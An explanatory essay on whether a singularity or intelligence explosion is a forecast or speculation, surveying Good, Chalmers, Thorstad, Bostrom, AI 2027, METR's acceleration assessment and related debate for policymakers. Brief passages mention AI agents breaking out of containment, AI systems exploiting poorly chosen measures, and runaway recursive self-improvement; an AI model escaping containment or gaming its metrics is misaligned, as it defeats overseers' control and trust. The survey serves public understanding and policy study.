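# Is the Singularity a Forecast or a Speculation? How Official Bodies Should Treat an Uncertain Intelligence Explosion

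## What is meant by the singularity and an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that would follow if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Advances that would otherwise take years would come in months or less. Nobody has seen one happen. Many people call this "the singularity", an older and looser term. In public debate, it usually means a point after which AI-driven change becomes too fast to foresee or control. In mathematics, it means a point where some quantity in a model goes to infinity.

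For decades the idea appeared mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. It is now much closer to being a government concern. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say political leaders should treat preparation as an urgent priority. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

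### Good's argument

The reasoning behind the term comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Alan Turing had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates Good's first version of the argument to 1959. The version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It goes like this:

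1. People build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine designs machines better than people do.
3. People designed the machine itself. A better designer than people can therefore make something better than it.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies to it, and then to its successor.

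Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. People often omit this condition when they quote him.

Step 1 of the argument is an assumption. Step 4 moves from what each machine could do to what it will do. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) fills this gap with an explicit condition that the sequence continues unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention stops it. Chalmers also points out that the argument presupposes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, which a critic might deny.

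The four steps also do not fix the size of each improvement or the time it takes. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the next improvement is 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good's reasoning requires, but their ability levels off at a little over 1.2 times that of the first machine. An explosion also requires that the improvements stay large enough and come fast enough, and most of the serious disagreement is about whether they would.

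An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), is more concrete about how the process might start. Good thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and a "baby Newton" only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" Good meant only that science would then advance far faster than ever before, not infinitely fast. He admitted that he might be wrong and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave us with machines that retrieve information superbly, translate languages and write uninspired poetry. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

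### Three claims that share a word

Good did not use the word "singularity", which the mathematician John von Neumann had used in the 1950s in a conversation about technology in general. The underlying idea is older. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 turned the doubling rate of coal output into a law of acceleration for all technology and went on to predict that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

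By the 2000s, the word "singularity" was used for so many different ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky complained of "Singularity paste" and distinguished three claims. He was writing in 2007 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI.

**Accelerating change** is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that technology improves at an ever faster pace, because it helps to make better technology, and that it does so along curves smooth enough to extrapolate. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the computing speed a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time of writing. From trends of this kind, Kurzweil inferred that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress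 at the 2001 rate. He uses "singularity" for the period when growth, though still finite, is so fast that the curve looks vertical to an unaided human.

**The event horizon** is a claim about knowledge more than speed, and it belongs to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Once something more intelligent than people is driving events, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued, we reach "a point where our models must be discarded". How the greater intelligence comes about is secondary. Vinge listed computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Yudkowsky explained the thought with chess: to know where Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer, will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. (You can still predict that it will beat you, so the horizon may hide less than Vinge supposed.)

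**The intelligence explosion** is Good's claim, in which the cause of the acceleration is specific: AI improves the thing that does the improving.

These claims support one another in their modest forms but, as Yudkowsky observed, conflict in their strong forms. Anyone who extends today's curves to the year 2099 is making the kind of prediction that Vinge considered impossible, and is also assuming, contrary to Good's argument, that human researchers will keep setting the pace of progress. Kurzweil rejected Vinge's horizon outright and thought we can reason sensibly about what lies beyond it. A smooth graph of computer prices supports Kurzweil's claim but is very weak evidence about whether AI can speed up AI research. Similarly, the absurdity an official might see in Kurzweil's cosmic curves is not a reason to reject Good's argument.

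The mathematical sense of "singularity" adds to the confusion because one version of Good's scenario reaches infinity in a finite time. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and AI systems do the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The intervals add up to four years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Chalmers, who takes the example from an early piece by Yudkowsky, notes that physics would prevent this. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Researchers who use such equations believe they might describe part of the process well and then fail. A singularity in the mathematical sense will therefore almost certainly not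 occur, but this does not tell us whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

The modern debate is mostly about a changed version of Good's 1965 claim. Good started from a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. Chan and colleagues need only AI systems that are good at AI research, a narrower skill that could arrive much sooner. They also describe the explosion in terms of speed, with years of progress made in months, whereas Good described human intelligence being "left far behind". AI might advance very fast for a year and then stall before it far surpassed human intelligence.

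### The loop, and one research task inside it

AI R&D automation is the share of AI research and development that AI systems do instead of people. In a small example from March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, asked an AI coding agent (a system that writes and runs programs by itself) to improve how a small language model trains.

As VentureBeat described it, the agent works much as a junior researcher would. It reads the training code and changes something, perhaps the learning rate, which governs how far the model adjusts itself at each step. It then trains the model for about five minutes and measures the model's error. It keeps the change if the error has fallen; otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time of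 a somewhat larger model by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. About 97% of the attempts failed to produce an improvement, but this hardly mattered because each took only five minutes of computer time and no one had to sit through it.

This was automated research, but the agent did not improve itself. It tuned a much weaker model that could never have done the agent's job, and Karpathy had set the task and the measure of success. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. It would happen here if improvements like these went into the next agent, which then looked for further improvements. An intelligence explosion also requires each round of improvement to make the following rounds faster or more productive, by enough to outweigh whatever is making further progress harder.

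Writers define recursive self-improvement differently. Ord uses the term very broadly, for cases where people still do nearly all the work as well as cases where they do none, and he includes loops whose gains quickly fade. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, from a strong form, in which it gets better at improving. The paper finds that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form and that most current loops level off after a few rounds. An announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun can therefore be true by Ord's definition but false by the stricter one.

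"Automation" is just as ambiguous. According to Anthropic's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026. But in August they completed only 26% of its research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision. A reader who saw only the first figure would think the company was much more automated than a reader who saw only the second would.

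In this loop, AI can improve software (algorithms, data and code), chip designs, and the factories that make the chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* classifies intelligence explosions by how many of these improvements they need. The software-driven kind, which needs no additional or better chips, gets the most attention because a company can put an improved AI system to work almost at once, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

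### Possibility, scenario and forecast

People who argue about an intelligence explosion often make different kinds of statement without noticing. A household boiler is enough to show the difference.

"The boiler could fail this winter" states a possibility. It rules out very little, and a winter without trouble does not prove it wrong. "Suppose the boiler fails on a Friday night in January, the engineer can't come until Monday, and there is a baby in the house" is a scenario, a course of events described for planning. It may persuade the family to buy an electric heater even though it doesn't estimate how likely that weekend is. "There is a one in ten chance that the boiler fails before April" is a forecast. It gives a probability and a date, so we can check it against what happens, though one boiler is not much evidence. If a landlord makes the same forecast for each of a hundred boilers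 and forty of them fail before April, the forecast was bad.

A conditional claim is another kind of statement. Someone can be sure that the pipes will freeze if the boiler fails in January and still think the boiler is in excellent health. Good's argument is also conditional, since he claimed that an intelligence explosion will follow if people build an ultraintelligent machine. He separately forecast that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but its failure neither refutes nor confirms the conditional claim.

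Vinge wrote, "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," arguing that the military and economic rewards of automation are too great for any ban to hold. This turns a possibility into a certainty, based entirely on a view about human competition rather than about computers. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think this way, for whom a transformation of society by AI is inevitable, from people who consider it merely likely, which is the only one of the two views that leaves room for a probability.

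Some researchers and company leaders regard an intelligence explosion as a forecast to plan on, because they expect AI systems, which already do part of the work of building their successors, to keep taking on more of it. Sceptics regard it as speculation that depends on a chain of unproven steps, and think officials should set it aside and deal with problems they can observe. Others, including Chan and colleagues, think it could happen and that governments should prepare for it, even though the evidence cannot yet settle the question.

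## The case for treating it as a forecast to plan on

People who hold this view expect an intelligence explosion as the ordinary result of work AI companies are already doing. They think a government that plans for steady progress is planning for the less likely future. They cite an argument from 2010 as a reason to think the process would keep going once it started, and many of them have concluded from measurements from 2026 that it has started.

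### Chalmers's argument

Good's reasoning runs several claims together, and a critic may want to accept some and reject others. The philosopher David Chalmers separated them. In his terms, "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. Chalmers then argues from three premises:

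1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

He gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. A critic who rejects these arguments has to hold, for example, that the brain is not wholly mechanical or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky.

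Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Similarly, making a brain simulation more exact would not make it more intelligent than the brain it copies. Machine learning is what Chalmers calls an extendible method, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system further. He expects AI to come from such a method or to lead to one soon. Today's systems come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

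The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the thesis implies that it is also a 10% better designer, so its successor gains another 10%, and the gains don't shrink from one machine to the next. After 49 steps of 10%, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold.

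Chalmers himself explains how the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have a ceiling, returns may diminish, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. But the argument needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of machine, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. The thesis can also be about any ability other than general intelligence, such as programming, if systems with more of that ability can create systems with still more, and if the abilities people care about rise along with it.

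He offers little evidence that even the weak version is true. Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on the paper, and expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of them had focused on the thesis, where he thought an opponent had the best chance. (David Thorstad has since done so: Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calls the growth assumptions scientifically implausible.)

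Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters", the condition about disasters, lack of motivation and deliberate prevention that Chalmers added to Good's argument. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. Chalmers excludes other obstacles to superintelligence because counting every obstacle as a defeater would make the conclusion trivially true. If AI+ systems turn out to be unable to design anything better than themselves, that inability does not count as a defeater, and the argument is wrong.

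Chalmers's prediction is too loose for officials to schedule much around. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, margins he chose to keep the prediction conservative. He distrusted dates extrapolated from computer hardware because he thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. People who plan on an explosion today expect it much sooner, and they base their dates on trends.

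### Clark's lecture at the IMF

The most prominent statement of this view so far is Clark (2026), published in *Import AI 477*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, and told economists, bankers and policymakers that "the singularity is here". He means that AI has begun to speed up science and technology so much that people will struggle to keep up.

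The evidence came from several fields. Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. In mathematics, AI systems have helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and settle the Jacobian conjecture. Biologists have used AI to design viruses from scratch, and drugs largely designed by AI are already in trials. AI systems also increasingly operate laboratory equipment by themselves, so they can run experiments as well as propose them. Clark stressed that the same underlying technology is behind all of these.

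Clark connected this to a problem economists know well. For half a century, most countries have employed more and more researchers while each researcher's output has fallen, apparently because ideas are getting harder to find. Clark thinks AI can change that by taking over part of the work. The audience should therefore expect more change than it now does, across science and not only in AI, and prepare for it. Clark spoke mainly about the benefits, and about the foresight and restraint people will need for everyone to share in them.

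Most of this evidence, such as the solved problem in fluid dynamics, shows what AI can do but not that it is speeding up its own improvement. The figure about code does come from AI development itself, but ten times as much code need not mean ten times as much progress. Clark also gave no number or date for the coming speed-up, which makes the lecture hard to score as a forecast. In June, in a live conversation hosted by Wisdom of Crowds, Clark had been more specific and, when pressed, named 2028 as the year for recursive self-improvement.

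### A doubled pace at one company

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published more direct evidence nineteen days after the lecture, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

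Twice the old pace may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough calculation of why it might not be. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

1. The capability of a model depends on the compute that goes into training it and on the quality of the algorithms. If growth in compute has not sped up, algorithms must be improving by more than the overall factor of two. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra takes two to three times the old rate.
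2. To find better algorithms, a company needs researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour has increased, progress rises with the square root of labour. Progress that is two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs still more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra settles on roughly ten times.

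Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put the figure at about twelve. Cotra compares this to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. If better AI then adds more labour, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year.

The second step assumes that labour counts for half of the result. If it counted for two-thirds, the range of four to nine would shrink to about three to five. That would still be a large effect, but it would match the staff's own estimate less closely.

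### Patel and others who changed their minds

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the news site Defense One that experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The title quotes someone who had expected slower progress.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a widely followed podcast on AI, explains a similar reversal in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to equal or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030.

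The argument draws on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one of them solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord has objected that these systems prove things but show very little sign of coming up with profound questions. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand something, whereas an AI company wants a model that trains more cheaply or performs better, and will accept an improvement that nobody understands. A system that keeps trying ideas from neighbouring fields is therefore worth more to an AI company than to a mathematics department.

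One critic replied that the hard part is deciding what to measure, because AI systems learn to exploit a poor measure. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen before and how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. The critic also asked where the training data would come from. Patel had helped fund a comparison of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. But the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, and an automated researcher could do that too.

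This argument is persuasive for abilities that a company can test in an afternoon, but less so for an ability such as running a project well for a year, where each test takes a year. Patel answers that the loop doesn't have to start with slow-to-test abilities. Patel says that today's systems are still worse than people at almost everything, but that systems good only at AI research could pack the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year, and that general ability would follow. This is the weak version of Chalmers's thesis, with AI research as the ability that amplifies itself.

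### *AI 2027* and its moving dates

The most detailed version of the forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is older than any of these. It tells a story with specific dates about an imaginary company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025, impressive but unreliable AI agents appear. In late 2025, OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in history. During 2027, AI takes over all of the company's coding and then advances to superintelligence. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down.

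AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They called the task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but they still aimed for accuracy. They made the story concrete so that readers could check later who had been right.

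*AI 2027* is therefore both a scenario and a forecast, and a note was added in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings. Its single most likely year for human-level AI was 2027, but its medians, the dates by which human-level AI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. These are consistent because someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, considers 2027 the most likely year but still thinks the event will probably not happen that year.

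Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July, after more data came in. The scenario predicted that the best score on a well-known programming benchmark would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. They also admitted an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. Progress in coding was on pace with the trajectory they had meant to show, but well behind the one they had drawn.

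By then their forecast dates had slipped later. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median up to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) again moved the forecasts slightly earlier.

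The largest revision followed METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean roughly when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI. They estimate that AI progress is already 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, five months ahead of the original scenario.

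Forecasters should revise when the evidence changes, and this group does so publicly and in both directions. But an official who planned around their medians in February would have prepared for quite a different decade from one who did so in November.

### Extending the line past the data

The new dates rest on about a year of faster progress at one company, mostly on tasks with clear answers, but the forecast is about machines that outperform every human researcher, including at choosing what to study. The measurement is also imprecise. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. At 1.1 times, a year now brings about 13 months of progress at the old rate, which hardly anybody would notice, while at 2.9 times it brings almost three years.

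Such differences grow as the line gets longer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can dramatically shift the dates it predicts. He thinks the shorter timelines are a move in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because a mistake in Anthropic's data could affect two of the methods. The main model now takes METR's estimate for Anthropic as an input, and another method extends a graph that Anthropic published. The main model was also too slow in August, when even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that they now think has happened. They suggest some explanations but reach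 no firm conclusion about what went wrong, so the model could be too fast in November.

The forecasters have a good reply to sceptics who say that curves always flatten. Their simplest method assumes that the recent pace continues without further acceleration, and it still puts the superhuman AI researcher before the end of 2027. Sceptics must therefore explain why this curve would flatten within months. They can still doubt that the scale being extended measures the abilities a researcher needs.

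Scott Aaronson, an academic computer scientist, replies differently. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, sceptical colleagues would have said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson has no patience with people who respond by naming a new test. His complaint about the sceptics' record is fair, but it doesn't show that the next prediction will come true. The old warning signs were signs of powerful AI, and a runaway loop requires more than that.

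In Chalmers's terms, these forecasts depend on the proportionality thesis holding for a few more steps. A year without visible bottlenecks is some evidence that it will, but poor evidence about the fiftieth step.

### Forecasters who work for AI companies

Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose value depends on people believing in its technology. Cotra notes that the company stated in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Investors like to hear that a product is about to start improving itself. Clark acknowledges that he both narrates these events and helps to cause them, but he still has an interest in being believed.

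There is also reason to be careful with Anthropic's reports about itself. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

Supporters of this view answer that many people outside the companies agree with them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, advised readers to be skeptical of insiders' predictions, but noted that Hinton and Bengio both thought superintelligence could be as little as five years away. Kokotajlo left OpenAI, and the *AI 2027* group now wants the whole industry to pause, which is hard to explain as an attempt to sell AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*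 (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models.

These replies show that the forecast is more than marketing, but the evidence still isn't independent. METR worked from data that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question, how much of the acceleration AI caused. Cotra, Patel and the *AI 2027* group all cite the same assessment, so their agreement adds less support than three independent assessments would.

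### What the forecast asks of officials

The forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Chalmers listed active prevention among his defeaters, and governments are among the few who could bring it about. Officials therefore can't treat this forecast like a weather forecast, because Lifland and colleagues are asking them to help keep it from coming true. They want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. Clark started from much the same expectation but talked mostly about sharing the benefits.

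Not everyone who wants a plan accepts the dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. They agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. On that view, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it would fail should the crucial events come later.

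## The case for treating it as speculation to set aside

Critics give three main reasons for setting the idea aside. Some think it is incoherent, because they doubt that "intelligence" is the sort of thing that could explode. Some think it is coherent but lacks good evidence. Others object mainly that it distracts officials from harms AI is already causing. Critics often make all three objections at once, but each needs a different reply, because an incoherent idea can't be true, an unsupported one may still be true, and even a true one can distract officials.

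### Whether the idea makes sense

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a well-known version of the first charge. They object to the familiar chart that ranks species by intelligence and places AI far beyond humans. They argue that nobody can measure intelligence across species on a single scale, and that what matters to society is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, people have gained power mostly through tools, so we are already "superintelligent" compared with our distant ancestors, whose brains were nearly the same as ours.

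On this view, we should compare AI with people who use AI, and the gap may be small. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They accept that chess is different, since a grandmaster using a chess computer can hardly improve on its moves, but they think few real tasks are like chess. Whether AI research is like chess is an empirical question, which we can't settle by analyzing the concept of intelligence.

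Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects to terms such as "super intelligence", which President Trump promoted at the United Nations in September 2026. Sinha believes such words distort how people understand computers and misdirect public concern.

The idea of an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on the disputed scale, though these are fair objections to loose talk of superintelligence. Chalmers's argument works for any ability that helps create more of itself. Chan and colleagues describe the explosion by the pace of AI progress, without ranking minds. Ord writes the feedback loop as equations, some of which give growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. The equations may describe nothing real, but they show that the idea is consistent. Even Thorstad, who thinks it should be uncontroversial that the idea is false, grants for the sake of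 argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that AI may approach the human level.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving machines will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are many times more intelligent than people and control our future. He concentrates on the claim about growth, especially the idea that the growth would last.

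According to Thorstad, most authors who describe growth as "accelerating" mean hyperbolic growth, which is faster than exponential. A quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage every year. At 2% a year, it takes about three and a half centuries to increase a thousandfold. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself keeps rising, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In one example from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months and reaches infinity after a year and a half.

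Thorstad uses the world's population as a warning example. It grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad expects four obstacles to slow AI in a similar way.

Discoveries get harder to make over time. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that machines would also find discoveries increasingly hard, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in the researcher. Small increases in difficulty also compound. If each improvement takes 10% more work than the one before, the fiftieth takes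 over a hundred times as much work as the first. But in Chalmers's example, the designer also becomes 10% more capable at each step. If that makes it work 10% faster, the fiftieth improvement takes no longer than the first. Whether improvements speed up or slow down therefore depends on whether the designer's speed or the difficulty grows faster.

The next obstacle he raises is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the whole process would run only ten times faster. That limit is enough to rule out Bostrom's curve, but not an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues understand it, since a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one.

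Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, adds that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. In his simulations, a machine that always chose the most promising test needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and 9.4 when they were quick. Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where testing can be very fast. This exception is large here because most AI research is done on computers, although a long training run is also a slow test.

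Chip progress also faces physical and economic limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, more energy would overheat them, and a new chip factory costs billions. These limits matter a great deal for an intelligence explosion that needs better chips, but less for one driven by software.

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

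This last argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. Elo ratings, which rank chess and Go players, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a straight line in Elo points is an exponential curve in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and they now have one. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI completes half the time, based on how long the same tasks take skilled people. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. A sceptic can object that task length isn't intelligence, but the same objection applies to Elo ratings.

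### Chalmers, Bostrom and the burden of proof

Thorstad then asks whether the idea's leading defenders have given strong enough reasons to outweigh these doubts. Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is a remark about Alan Turing, whose design ability was supposedly only a little above average but who produced a computer where most people would have produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one early moment in the history of computing, before anybody had used up the easy ideas. A sceptic can accept that growth was fast then and still expect it to slow. Chalmers also shifts from Turing's ability as a designer to the intelligence of what he designed. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer.

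Bostrom offers more detail, and a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the machine does its own designing, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*, which gives exponential growth. To get infinite intelligence in finite time, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, which makes the rate proportional to *I*².

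Bostrom takes this assumption from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Thorstad's most damaging reply is that this history points to rising recalcitrance. Citing economists, he notes that research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that companies kept up the pace by spending enormously more. Capacity doubling every eighteen months would show that each improvement became easier relative to what came before only if effort had stayed the same. The doubling also measures chip capacity, which is not the same as intelligence.

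He finds Bostrom's other reasons either plausible but too small, or mere restatements of the hope. Training a system on the whole Library of Congress would improve it, for example, but there is no reason to think it would suddenly produce superintelligence. A single insight into software might do so, but Bostrom gives no evidence that it would.

Thorstad concludes that believers in the singularity carry the burden of proof. He argues that such an unusual claim starts out improbable, and that showing it is physically possible or that a few considerations favour it isn't enough. Until its defenders produce much better evidence, he thinks we should give it a low probability. He also concludes that plans to make AI companies share enormous windfall profits become less urgent, and that one well-known argument that AI will destroy humanity loses a premise, since slower progress gives rivals and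 governments time to react.

This is a sound rule about what to believe, but the burden of proof should be proportionate to the claim. Thorstad is arguing against a very large claim, that machines will end up as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Someone who thinks AI might make five years of progress in one year needs far less evidence, and most of Thorstad's argument doesn't apply to that smaller claim. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast is some of the evidence he asked for. By his standard, it is again a single point on the curve, though a better placed one than Turing.

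The rule also doesn't settle what officials should do about a low probability. Officials build flood defences even against floods that will probably not come this decade. Williams, who counts himself a "responsible" sceptic, says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive. He therefore thinks that sceptics must accept that they could be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He thinks their best arguments show, at most, that the believers are wrong about speed and scale.

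### Sixty years without an explosion

A simpler argument is that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that in the sixty years since Good's essay there had been "exactly zero instances" of what it described. Systems built to improve themselves had made small gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off. People, not models, had devised every major design advance. Performance had risen smoothly with compute, and El Louadi saw no bend in the curve that would suggest a machine was speeding up its own development.

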